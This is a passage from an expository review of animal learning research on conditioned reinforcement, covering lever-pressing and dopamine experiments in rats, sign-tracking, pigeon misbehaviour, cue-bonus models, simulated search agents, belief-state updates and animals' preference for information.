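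The lever test for A always came before the one for B, so the rats in the first experiment might have ignored A because they weren't used to the levers. But the rats in the second experiment pressed for A even though the tests came in the same order. A bigger problem is that removing the tray may have discouraged the rats from thinking about food. Earlier work by Burke and colleagues suggests that expecting a particular food can also support lever pressing, so the first experiment doesn't show that inference never makes a cue worth working for.

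Cherkaoui's third experiment found a similar difference in people. Second-order cues supported conditioned reinforcement more than preconditioned cues did.

### Dopamine bursts that taught without adding value

If a burst of dopamine is the brain's TD error, an artificial burst should raise the value of whatever cue came just before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that tested this. In each, researchers used light from implanted fibres to switch on dopamine neurons in one group of rats. A control group got the same light, but their neurons did not respond to it.

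The first experiment had eight rats in each group and relied on blocking. The rats learned that a light, A, came before a sound, X. Then A and a new sound, C, came together, again followed by X. Rats would normally learn little about C, because A already predicted X. In one group, the researchers set off a one-second burst just as X began on these trials. Later, X came before food. The rats given bursts then looked for food when they heard C, but the control rats did not, so the bursts had helped rats learn that C led to X. However, the rats given bursts pressed a lever for C no more than the control rats did.

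This failure to press is weaker evidence than it seems, because C might have failed as a reinforcer even if the dopamine burst had given it value. González and colleagues trained rats with a light and a sound presented together before food, 32 times a day for four days. The rats then pressed a new lever a good deal if it produced both, but if it produced only the sound, they pressed no more than rats hearing a sound that was new to them. They may have learned the combination as a single cue, or they may have associated the food mostly with the light. The rats in the dopamine experiment had also learned about C only in combination with a light and then heard it alone.

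The second experiment avoids this problem because the rats heard each sound separately. The two theories also predict opposite results for it. Rats that hear A before B 12 times, and later learn that B comes before food, look for food when they hear A. After 48 pairings of A and B they do so less, apparently because they come to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone. If dopamine speeds up learning about which event follows which, adding a burst to each of 12 pairings should act like extra practice and make the rats look for food less. If it adds value to A, they should look for food more. The 14 rats given the bursts did not look for food more during A than during a comparison sound, and they did not press a lever to hear A.

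In the third experiment, six rats received 280 bursts, each just after a light. They learned faster than the control rats when the light changed what the next sound meant, but they did not press more for the light. Both groups pressed more for the light than for the sounds, a preference that could easily have been credited to dopamine if there had been no control group. The researchers suggest that the light may have caught the rats' attention or drawn them towards the levers below it.

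These results challenge the mechanism proposed in the simplest TD account, in which dopamine bursts carry the error that updates cached values. Bursts of roughly the right length at the right time changed what the rats knew without making them want the cues. The TD rule itself may still describe how cues gain value. For example, it correctly predicted that rats would work for a second-order cue but not for a preconditioned one.

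The experiments do not rule out that dopamine can add value. The same rats would press a lever to activate these neurons directly. Another research group had found that a cue can become a conditioned reinforcer if it is paired directly with dopamine stimulation many times and no other event follows. The researchers suggest that brief, well-timed bursts mainly teach animals which event follows which, while longer or less precisely timed releases, such as those caused by addictive drugs, can make cues excessively attractive.

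### Does the cue enter the reward function?

Rigoli uses the devaluation experiments to support his view that a cue first gains a cached value, which then enters the reward function the animal uses for planning. He uses the term "acquired incentives" for outcomes that become ends through learning.

Suppose a visual cue has a cached value of 0.8 for a rat, and sugar is now worth nothing to it. The rat is certain that pressing a lever will produce the cue. If it plans only for sugar, pressing the lever is worth 1 × 0 = 0. If its reward function includes the cue's cached value, pressing is worth 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the rat has a reason to press.

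Rigoli's reply to the objection that cached value is by definition not reward leaves the two hard to tell apart. One difference should be how long the cue keeps working. If a light itself had a fixed reward of 1, pressing a lever for it would keep paying off, and the rat would have no reason to stop. In fact, conditioned reinforcers weaken without food. Rigoli can answer that the number in the reward function falls along with the cached value, but then the animal revises this "reward" after each disappointment, just as it would revise a prediction. (He also points out that an extinguished response can return in a new place. Whether this happens with acquired incentives is an open question.)

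The disagreement is partly about words, but Rigoli also makes a substantive claim, that animals use cached values to plan. Parkinson's lever test cannot settle this, because an actor–critic agent would also press for the cue after the food had been spoiled, without needing a plan or a changed reward function.

A different order of training could separate the two explanations. Rats would first learn that pressing a lever turns on a light that means nothing to them. Experimenters would then remove the lever, pair the light with food, and make the food repulsive. If they then returned the lever but it no longer turned on the light, a rat that plans to get the light should press straight away, while a rat that relies only on reinforcement should not, because nothing of value had ever followed a press. Planning to get food would not explain the pressing, because the rat would no longer want the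 food.

Rigoli suspects that cues resist devaluation only after long training, because actions that animals learn for food often follow that pattern, but he says that nobody has tested this for conditioned reinforcement. The psychologist Peter Holland's work gives some reason to doubt Rigoli's idea. He found that rats' responses to a signal for food still depended on the food's value after extended training, although he measured responses to the signal and not work to produce it. The effect may also depend on where the food is devalued. *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) found this for rats that handle a lever signalling food.

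It is also unclear where the brain would store a cue as an end in itself. Researchers suspect a part of the amygdala, but Rigoli says that only the orbitofrontal cortex has been tested with this question in mind. He adds that most mathematical models of conditioning don't separate a cue's own value from the value of the reward it brings to mind.

Rigoli suggests that treating a means as an end saves effort. A chess player cannot work through every possible game, and a hunter cannot foresee every turn of a hunt. If money nearly always leads to good things, seeking money is much easier than planning what to do with it. Computer scientists use subgoals for a similar purpose, breaking a long task into shorter ones. But a planner that tracks what its subgoals are for should drop one as soon as it stops being useful, while an animal might keep pursuing an acquired incentive.

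Rigoli also thinks that people can acquire incentives just by watching others pursue them. In one study, children aged three to five did a task in which correct answers earned them plastic discs, and the discs made no difference to their performance. After they saw other children receive discs, they performed better on another task for discs. Rigoli considers this study and others like it the best evidence for such learning, because the children never saw a disc exchanged for anything. But nobody showed them that the discs were useless, so they may have concluded from seeing other children get them that discs were good for something.

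### A cue as the sign of a desire

Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, takes a different view of what the cue does. The paper starts from a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that wanting something for its own sake means that the brain's reward system treats it as a reward when it arrives. Pober thinks a desire must instead involve the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding, because a desire has to move us before we get what we want.

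One of Pober's examples is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult, he salivates when he sees the wrapper but finds the bar far too sweet when he bites into it. On the original theory, he does not want a Milky Way, though he may want the taste he remembers. On Pober's theory, he does want one, because his reward system predicted that it would be rewarding.

The wrapper is a conditioned stimulus, a cue that has come to predict a reward. Pober describes conditioned stimuli as "more like indicators of standing desires", the lasting desires that people have even when they are asleep, and denies that Homer wants the wrapper instrumentally, that is, for the sake of the chocolate. On this view, when Schultz's monkeys saw the light that came before juice, the response of their dopamine neurons was a sign that they wanted juice, not that they also wanted the light.

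A cue can predict a reward without helping to produce it. An agent needs the key to open a chest, so the key helps produce the reward. The monkeys' light only signaled when to press the lever, and they still had to press it to get the juice. An animal could respond strongly to such a light without wanting to turn it on.

The rats in Parkinson's experiment are harder to explain this way, because they worked to produce the cue. According to Pober, an animal wants something if its reward system responds to cues that predict it. The visual cue could still reinforce a new action in these rats, which suggests that their reward system still responded to it. By Pober's definition, they would still want sugar, even though it had made them sick. Homer also wants something he will not enjoy, but he does not know that yet. It seems more natural to agree with Rigoli that the rats wanted the cue. Rescorla's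 tone raises the same difficulty, since animals kept responding to it after they had stopped responding to the cue that came between it and the food.

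## How reward cues attract and bias actions

In the lever experiments, a rat had to press a lever to make the cue appear. Cues usually appear without the animal doing anything, but they can still change how it acts. A hungry animal may approach and handle a cue even though this earns it no reward, and may keep doing so even when it loses food as a result.

### The Brelands' raccoon and pigs

Keller and Marian Breland ran an Arkansas business that trained animals for fairs, shop displays and television commercials. They had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species, with a good deal of success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

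The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box in return for food. He managed this with one coin, though he rubbed it against the inside of the box and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When he had to deposit two coins, he spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time although it never earned him food, and the Brelands gave up their planned piggy bank display.

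Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away had a similar problem. They usually had to deposit four or five coins for each reward, and at first they did this quickly. After some weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough to eat in a day. Making the animals hungrier made this behaviour stronger.

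The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". In their view, learned behaviour gradually gives way to whatever the species does by instinct to get food. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing may remove the shell of a crayfish. This explains what the animals did better than it explains why they did it to inedible coins. But the coins had regularly come before food, so they were reward cues.

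One of the chicken acts shows more clearly how a cue can attract actions. A chicken pulled a loop to swing a toy bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, food arrived at the other end of her cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, trained chickens chased the ball and pecked it all over the field. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so food could not have strengthened the chasing. The ball's movement probably also mattered. Other chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide, and about a fifth of them failed because they grabbed the capsules and pounded them on the floor. They almost always began doing this only after the capsules started to roll.

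These are trainers' reports, not controlled experiments. The Brelands did not give other raccoons or pigs coins that were never paired with food, so we can't tell how much of the handling came from the pairing and how much from the animals' interest in small objects.

### Pecking that costs food

Experiments with pigeons provide firmer evidence. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) starts from two of them. In one, Brown and Jenkins (1968) lit a key, a small disc that a pigeon can peck, shortly before delivering food. The food came whatever the birds did, but they began to peck the key anyway. They took up pecking more quickly than birds that got food only if they pecked.

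The following year, Williams and Williams gave pigeons food only on trials in which they did not peck the lit key. The birds pecked less than before but did not stop, so they got less food than they could have.

Ordinary reinforcement should have stopped the birds from pecking. Suppose a pigeon holds back on 60% of trials, so that the lit key is worth 0.6. If the bird pecks, no food comes and the TD error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which should make pecking less likely. If it holds back, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which should make holding back more likely. The birds were also not pecking to see the light, since it came on by itself. The lit key was therefore a pursued cue, although it was still a fairly good sign that food might come.

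### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Psychologists call this behaviour sign-tracking, which means approaching and handling the cue instead of going to where the reward arrives. An animal that goes there when the cue appears is goal-tracking. In the usual test for rats, a lever slides into the chamber for eight seconds, then withdraws, and a food pellet drops into a cup. The rat gets the pellet whether or not it touches the lever.

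Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled the results of 1,878 rats that had gone through five sessions of this test. They gave each rat a score based on three measures:

Response bias = (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)

Probability difference = share of trials with a lever press − share of trials with a cup entry

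Latency score = (average time to enter the cup − average time to press the lever) / 8

The measures cover only what a rat did while the lever was out, and the third is divided by 8 because the lever stayed out for eight seconds. A rat's score for a session is the average of the three measures, and its final score is the average of its scores for sessions four and five. A score of 1 means the rat strongly favours the lever, and −1 means it strongly favours the cup.

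For example, a rat that presses the lever 60 times and enters the cup 15 times has a response bias of 45/75 = 0.6. If it presses the lever on 96% of trials and enters the cup on 36%, its probability difference is also 0.6. If it takes two seconds on average to reach the lever and six to reach the cup, its latency score is 4/8 = 0.5. The session score is then about 0.57.

Meyer and colleagues classed rats with scores of at least 0.5 as sign-trackers and rats with scores of −0.5 or lower as goal-trackers.

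| Group | Rats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-trackers | 657 | 35% |
| Intermediate | 650 | 35% |
| Goal-trackers | 571 | 30% |

These shares depend on the cut-off, which Meyer and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. They also found that the mix varied considerably between suppliers and between batches from the same supplier, so 35% is not a fixed property of rats.

The goal-trackers learned to go to the cup when the lever appeared about as quickly as the sign-trackers learned to go to the lever. Another 51 rats, which were shown the lever and given food at unrelated times, learned neither response. The lever seems to have predicted food equally well for goal-trackers and sign-trackers, but only the sign-trackers found it attractive. An animal can evidently value a cue without being drawn to it.

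The score also predicts how hard a rat will work for the cue. The test is like the two-lever tests described earlier, except that the rat can poke its nose into two holes, one of which makes the lever appear briefly. Meyer and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 between the score and the rats' efforts to produce the lever, so the score accounts for about 40% of the variation in those efforts. This is a strong link for a behavioural test, but many rats must have worked harder or less hard than their scores suggested.

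An experiment on rats' brains suggests that their attraction to a cue can change after they have learned what it predicts. In *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control*, Campus, Covelo and colleagues (2019) first trained rats and sorted them by score into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, using looser cut-offs of 0.3 and −0.3. They then added receptors to neurons that run from the front of the brain to part of the thalamus, so that a drug could activate or quieten this pathway. Activating it in sign-trackers lowered their scores, and quietening it in goal-trackers raised theirs. The drug had no effect on rats without the added receptors.

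The result for sign-trackers is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the treated and untreated groups already differed before treatment. But only the treated rats changed, so the earlier difference can't explain all of the effect.

### Pavlovian–instrumental transfer

A cue can also strengthen actions that are not directed at it. Suppose a rat hears a sound and then gets food, regardless of what it does. In separate sessions without the sound, it learns to press a lever for food. When the experimenter later plays the sound with the lever available, the rat presses more, although it has never before heard the sound while pressing. Psychologists call this Pavlovian–instrumental transfer, because what the animal learned about a cue carries over to an action it learned in order to get a reward.

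The effect can be specific to one reward. A rat might learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. If it then hears a sound that used to come before pellets, its pressing increases mainly on the pellet lever. In general transfer, by contrast, a cue increases effort for a reward it never predicted. If the sound used to come before a third food, which neither lever produces, the rat would still press harder for pellets or sugar water.

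These two effects rely on different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In 2011 Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine reported that damaging or silencing its outer part, the shell, reduced specific transfer, while doing the same to its core reduced general transfer. These results suggest that a cue can bring a particular food to mind and can also make an animal more eager to work for rewards of any kind.

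Experimenters usually use sounds for these tests. As Meyer and colleagues point out, a visible cue in a specific place can draw the rat away from the lever it is supposed to press. Such a cue might make the rat more motivated to get food while also keeping it from pressing the lever.

### A bonus for approaching the cue

Dayan and colleagues explain the pigeons' behaviour by adding a bonus for one particular action. Their model keeps three estimates and updates each in proportion to its prediction error. Two are the values of the actions, *q*(hold back) and *q*(peck), which the bird learns from what follows each. The third, *v*, is the average reward on trials with the lit key, whatever the bird does. The bird then compares two scores:

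Score(hold back) = (1 − ω) × *q*(hold back)

Score(peck) = (1 − ω) × *q*(peck) + ω × *v*

The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much the cue counts compared with what the bird has learned about its actions. (The original equations also subtract *v* from both action values, which lowers both scores equally and so does not affect the choice.) Only pecking gets the bonus, because pigeons naturally peck things that signal food.

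Suppose ω is 0.8 and a bird has fully learned that holding back earns 1 and pecking earns 0. The bird has been getting food on half the trials, so *v* is 0.5. Holding back scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and pecking scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Pecking scores higher even though the bird has correctly learned that it earns nothing.

The model also allows for some randomness. The probability of holding back is

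*P*(hold back) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ*d*))

where *d* is the score for holding back minus the score for pecking, and μ (mu) sets how reliably the bird picks the higher score. With μ = 5 and *d* = −0.2, the bird holds back on about 27% of trials. It then gets less food than before, so *v* falls and the bonus shrinks. Behaviour settles where *v* equals the probability of holding back:

| Weight on the cue (ω) | Score difference (*d*) | Trials on which the bird holds back and eats |
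|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 95% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 38% |

The bonus therefore limits itself, because a bird that always pecked would never get food after the light, and the light would lose its value. This fits the finding that pigeons peck less, but do not stop, when pecking cancels the food. The same bonus encourages pecking when food comes regardless, or when the bird has to peck for it, which may be why pigeons take up pecking so easily.

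Dayan and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated maze of 8 by 12 squares. Food lies just inside a fence, and a light that the agent has learned to associate with food comes on somewhere else. When ω is small, the agent goes to the food. When ω is large, the agent goes to the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, the outcome depends on where the agent starts, and an agent that starts within a certain region around the light will probably visit the light first.

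The model shows that a bonus of this kind is enough to produce the misbehaviour, but not that animals compute one. Dayan and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the effect, and decided in advance that the bonus would go to pecking and to approaching the light. They suggest that the same mechanism might explain why a dieter gives in to a cream bun. Even without being short-sighted, the dieter may be drawn to something nearby that signals food, and willpower would then consist partly in reducing ω. Many economists would instead blame impatience, meaning that people give too much weight to immediate rewards.

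### Values for separate features

The bonus doesn't explain why some rats go to the lever and others to the cup, because a single value for the whole situation ("lever out, cup in its usual place") doesn't distinguish between the two.

In 2014 Florian Lesaint and colleagues proposed a model that gives separate values to features such as the lever and the cup. The lever appears only just before food, so it keeps a high value. The cup is always there, and a rat that inspects it between trials usually finds it empty, which lowers its value. A rat that follows these stored values will go to the lever. The model also contains a planner, which predicts where the food will arrive and directs the rat to the cup. Rats differ in how much weight they give each system, and a rat that weights them more evenly will switch between lever and cup, as the intermediate rats did.

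### Simulated agents that follow radio cues

Engineers have recently built a similar cue-driven component into artificial agents on purpose. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents, such as drones, searching a building for a hidden radio transmitter. The building is a 24 by 36 grid of one-metre squares. A search succeeds when the agents' measurements are good enough to locate the transmitter to within about half a metre.

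The agents use two kinds of cue. The first is gates, which are openings such as doors that may lead to a clear line of sight to the transmitter. The second is areas without GPS, where an agent loses track of its own position and so measures the transmitter's position badly. Shan and colleagues assume that the agents already know what each kind of cue predicts.

At every step, an agent does the following:

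1. It receives a reward made up of several parts: up to 1 for a strong signal, −1.2 for a collision, 8 for entering a gate from a place without a line of sight, −8 for entering an area without GPS, and 100 for completing the search. It also pays a small cost, which rises as its battery runs down and time passes.
2. It updates an action value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and separately a state value, *V*(*s*), each with its own TD error.
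3. It scores each possible move as *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *g*. The bonus *g* is +|*V*(*s*)| if the move leads into a gate from a place without a line of sight, −|*V*(*s*)| if it leads into an area without GPS, and 0 otherwise.
4. It chooses among the moves at random, but strongly favours those with higher scores, and increasingly so as training goes on.

The gate is a rewarded cue because entering it earns 8. It also attracts the agent through the bonus in step 3, which works much like the pigeon's bonus for pecking. The bonus has to differ between moves, since adding the same number to every score wouldn't change the choice.

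Shan and colleagues compared four versions of the agent: one with ordinary action values only, one with the cue bonus added, one with a planner added, and one with both. The planner replays remembered moves to improve its own action values, and the agent relies on it more when its predictions have been accurate. Averaged over 40 runs, the version with both settled into efficient searches first, after about 200 of the 1,200 training episodes. The version with only the bonus passed through gates fairly reliably by episode 100, and in the example shown, its search at the end of training took 31 steps. The version with only the planner also found the transmitter, but its routes passed close to an area without GPS that the full version avoided by a wide margin.

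Guidi and colleagues, from the same group, had reported a similar pattern over 60 runs, with cue rewards of 5 and −5. Agents with the cue component became competent well before agents that learned only from the results of their actions. Both papers present these gains as learning curves, so it is hard to tell exactly how much training the cues save.

It is also not entirely clear what produced the gains, because the cue rewards could speed up learning without the bonus. However, Shan and colleagues say that the agents without a bonus came close to the area without GPS because the penalty spread slowly through their action values. This suggests that those agents received at least the penalty, and that the bonus had its own effect.

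The simulations don't test misleading cues. Gates always count as good and areas without GPS as bad, and the transmitter stays in the same place throughout training. An agent with correct hints about a building ought to learn faster than one without them. A harder test would include a gate that leads to an empty room, or a shortcut through an area without GPS that is worth temporarily losing position.

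The bonus formula suggests that a misleading gate could repeatedly draw an agent away from its best move. Suppose an agent stands next to a useless gate, in a square where *V* is 50. The best move leads away from the gate and has an action value of 50. Entering the gate adds a two-step detour, which lowers the value to about 48 with a discount factor of 0.98, leaving aside the reward of 8 for entering. Without the bonus, the agent would slightly prefer the best move. With the bonus, entering the gate scores 48 + 50 = 98, against 50 for the best move, so the agent almost always enters. If it steps back out to the same square, the same bonus applies again.

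More experience would not necessarily help the agents. The pigeon's bonus shrinks when the light stops predicting food. In the agents' formula, the size of the bonus depends on *V*, but its sign depends only on whether the designers labelled the square a gate or an area without GPS. Even if an agent learned that its surroundings were bad and *V* fell to −20, the formula would still add 20 to the score for entering the gate.

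Guidi and colleagues describe a way for agents to learn which cues to trust. During initial exploration, an agent would record how much reward follows each cue and give the cue a positive or negative value accordingly. If the agent kept updating these values, including their signs, a gate that led nowhere could lose its attraction, but only after the agent had entered it a few times.

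## How cues change beliefs about progress

In the key maze, the agent could see whether it held a key and whether there was a chest to open. In many tasks, an agent can't see its progress so directly. A baker can't see whether the middle of a loaf is done, and a programmer can't see whether a program still has bugs, so they go by the colour of the crust or by whether the tests pass. Such cues can change what an agent does simply because they are evidence of its progress.

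### Belief states

Suppose a gate stands between the agent and the chest. The agent has just pulled a lever that opens the gate half the time, but it can't see the gate, which is in another room. A lamp next to the lever comes on with probability 0.9 if the gate is open and 0.3 if it is shut. Opening the gate completes this stage of the task and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0, and there is no discounting.

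A belief state is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the states it might be in, based on everything it has observed and done. Before the agent looks at the lamp, its belief state is 0.5 for "open" and 0.5 for "shut". Bayes' rule gives the new belief *b′* after an observation *o*:

*b′*(*s*) = *P*(*o* | *s*) × *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o*)

The agent multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance of seeing *o* in that state. It then divides by the overall chance of seeing *o*, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the lamp comes on, the probability that the gate is open becomes

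0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 as well. If the lamp stays dark, the same calculation gives 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, so a missing cue is also evidence.

The lamp comes on 60% of the time, so the expected reward after looking at it averages 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before looking. Looking helps only if the agent can use what it learns, for example by pulling the lever again when the lamp stays dark.

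When the agent acts between observations, the hidden state may change, and the update needs an extra step. The agent first works out where its action *a* could have led from each state, and then weighs the results by the new observation:

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

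How much a repeated cue should raise a belief depends on whether it is independent of the first. If the lamp flashes a second time, and the two flashes are independent evidence, the belief rises from 0.75 to 0.9. But if a short circuit would make the lamp flash every time, the second flash adds no evidence. An agent that wrongly treated ten such flashes as independent would be more than 99.99% sure that the gate was open, when it should still be only 75% sure.

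### Producing the cue at will

If the agent also has a button that controls the lamp directly, pressing it is certain to turn on the lamp whether the gate is open or shut. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the gate is open as 1 × 0.5 / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5. This is the same as before the press, so the agent has learned nothing about the gate.

| Event | Chance if gate is open | Chance if gate is shut | Correct belief that gate is open |
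|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp comes on by itself | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Lamp stays dark | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 |
| Agent presses the button and lamp comes on | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that relies on a cached value calculates differently. It has learned from experience that a lit lamp is worth 0.75, and that value doesn't depend on why the lamp is lit. Pressing the button therefore raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. The TD error is +0.25, which makes the agent more likely to press the button again, even though the press didn't affect the gate.

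Further learning may correct this. Suppose the agent always goes on to check the gate, and half of the lit lamps it sees are ones it lit itself. The stored value will then drift towards 0.625, the average of 0.75 and 0.5. That is too high for a lamp the agent has lit and too low for one that came on by itself. As with the rat's light, the button loses its attraction if the agent keeps separate values for the two cases.

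Reasoning with beliefs doesn't guarantee the right answer either. An agent that doesn't know what the button does would apply the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and also arrive at 0.75. It can avoid the mistake only if it knows that it caused the cue.

### Do cues reinforce or only inform?

A rat may press a lever for a light because the light strengthens pressing, as in the actor–critic model. But the light also carries information about food, and some psychologists think this information explains most or all of the pressing.

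Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction hypothesis, first proposed in 1969, combines the two ideas. He accepted that cues reinforce behaviour, but argued that how strongly they do so depends on how much they shorten the expected wait for food. If food comes *T* seconds after the start of a trial on average, and *t* seconds after the cue, the proportional reduction in delay is (*T* − *t*)/*T*. A light that comes on 15 seconds before food signals a 75% reduction if the average wait is 60 seconds, but no reduction if the average wait is 15 seconds.

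The hypothesis also predicts how animals divide their responses between two keys. Suppose the average wait for food from the start of a trial is 120 seconds, the left key leads to a cue that comes 30 seconds before food, and the right key leads to one that comes 90 seconds before. The left cue shortens the expected wait by 90 seconds and the right cue by 30, so the animal should make 90/(90 + 30), or 75%, of its responses on the left key.

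This account resembles the TD rule because in both, a cue reinforces an action to the extent that it raises the animal's expectations. A light that always comes 15 seconds before food has a fixed value, but it produces only a small TD error if the animal already expected food soon.

In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) varied how often each of two responses produced a cue for food, without changing how often food came. The animals' choices followed the rate of the cues, much as choices usually follow the rate of food. This is a difficulty for Fantino's delay-reduction theory, which has no term for the effect of cue rate.

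That result seems to support the view that cues reinforce behaviour as food does. A few years later, Shahan (2010) questioned this view in *Conditioned reinforcement and response strength*. Psychologists often measure the strength of a behaviour by how well it survives a disruption, such as feeding the animal beforehand. Changes in conditioned reinforcement did not seem to affect strength measured this way. Shahan therefore considered a "signpost" account, in which a cue guides the animal towards food and the animal produces the cue to help it get the food. He thought that even food might not work by strengthening the behaviour before it, and that this possibility deserved serious study.

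*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which, once a response in one place had earned food, pigeons had to move to another place to get more. The birds increasingly switched places after eating, as though the food were a sign that more was available elsewhere. If food simply strengthened the response before it, they should have stayed where they had just eaten. Children behaved similarly in a later study.

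This is good evidence against the simplest strengthening account, but the TD rule can explain it. If the agent's state includes where it last ate, and going right has been rewarded after eating on the left, the agent can learn a high value for going right in that state without working out what the food signals.

Two of the earlier rat experiments are also hard to explain if cues only provide information about rewards. Parkinson's rats worked for a cue that signaled sugar they no longer wanted, though information about unwanted sugar should have been useless to them. Sharpe's rats looked for food when they heard a preconditioned sound but did not press a lever to hear it, so information about food was not enough to make them work for the sound.

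### Choosing less food for the sake of a signal

Animals will also work for information they can't use. In the 1950s L. B. Wyckoff gave pigeons a white key that produced food every 30 seconds in some periods and none in others, with no sign of which period it was. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red in the good periods and green in the bad ones, without changing when food came. The pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal.

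Pigeons will give up food for signals that show whether food is coming. In 2009, Gipson and colleagues reported that pigeons preferred an option that gave food on 50% of trials over one that gave food on 75%. After a pigeon chose the 50% option, one signal showed that food would come and another that it would not. The signals after the 75% option left the outcome uncertain.

According to *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022), pigeons and starlings have accepted 80% less food in exchange for information, and rats have given up at least 20%. Monkeys have given up water for clear signals about how much water was coming.

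There are two main explanations. The information hypothesis is that animals dislike uncertainty and that anything that removes it is a primary reward. Evolution could have favoured this preference because information is usually useful outside the laboratory. The conditioned reinforcement hypothesis is that the animals choose the option because its good-news signal has become a conditioned reinforcer.

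If the information hypothesis is right, animals should find a signal that no food is coming as attractive as a signal that food is certain, because both remove the same amount of uncertainty. But in several experiments, pigeons would not keep working when the only signal they could earn was the one for no food. The hypothesis also implies that animals should want information most when food and no food are equally likely, and one study of pigeons failed to find this.

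The problem with the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis is that bad news should discourage choosing the informative option as much as good news encourages it. If that option has a 50% chance of food, the good signal raises the value from 0.5 to 1 and the bad signal lowers it from 0.5 to 0. These prediction errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, so the option is still worth 0.5, less than the uninformative option's 0.75.

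The hypothesis can still work if bad news counts for less. Suppose a bad signal has only a fraction *k* of its normal effect on the value of the informative option, *q*. This value settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5 × *k* × *q*, so *q* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 1, the option is worth 0.5. If *k* is ⅓, it is worth 0.75, the same as the uninformative option, so Gipson's pigeons would have to discount bad news by more than two thirds. If they ignored it completely, the option would be worth 1. Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues have suggested why an animal might discount bad news. In the wild, a predator that knows it won't catch its prey can give up the chase and use the time for something else, whereas a pigeon in an experiment has to sit through the wait.

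Ajuwon and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by removing one signal at a time. They split 24 rats into three groups of eight and trained them for 14 daily sessions to choose between two levers. Each lever gave food on 50% of trials after a ten-second delay. The sounds that followed the uninformative lever didn't predict whether food would come. After the informative lever, the first group heard one sound before food and a different sound before no food. The second group heard a sound before food and silence before no food. The third group heard silence before food and a sound before no food.

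| Signals after choosing the informative lever | Choices of that lever in the last three sessions |
|---|---|
| Good news and bad news | 99.8% |
| Good news only | 98.8% |
| Bad news only | 90% |

All three groups strongly preferred the informative lever, though the rats that heard a sound only when no food was coming took longer to develop the preference. The information hypothesis doesn't explain why they were slower. The conditioned reinforcement hypothesis doesn't easily explain why they developed a preference at all, since they never heard a sound that came before food.

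Ajuwon and colleagues note that silence may have become a good-news signal for these rats. The rats spent about 1.8 seconds with their heads in the food tray when silence meant that food was coming, but only 0.7 seconds during the bad-news sound. Animals usually learn more easily that the presence of something predicts food than that its absence does, which might explain why these rats took longer. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that a preference for information probably plays some part alongside conditioned reinforcement.

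The problem is hard to avoid in this kind of experiment. If one observation lowers a belief, its absence has to raise it, as with the dark lamp. An experimenter therefore can't give an animal a bad-news signal without making the absence of that signal at least slightly good news. This is still true when the good-news sound is removed, though the good news is then harder to notice.

When a cue gives useful information, it is even harder to tell whether an animal wants the cue or the information. *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat* describes rats that could press a lever to see a cue showing which of the other levers currently worked. When the researchers punished wrong choices with shocks, all the rats checked more. Once the shocks stopped, the goal-trackers and control rats soon returned to their usual level of checking, but the sign-trackers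 kept checking a lot. The need to avoid shocks explains why the rats checked more, but not why the sign-trackers continued. The cue itself may have reinforced their checking, or the checking may have become a habit.

### Stamps that nobody earned

People respond to signs of progress even when they can see that the signs change nothing. In 2006 Ran Kivetz, Oleg Urminsky and Yuhuang Zheng studied café loyalty cards. Some customers received a card with ten empty spaces for stamps, and others received a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped. Both groups had to buy ten coffees to get a free one, but the customers with the two bonus stamps finished sooner.

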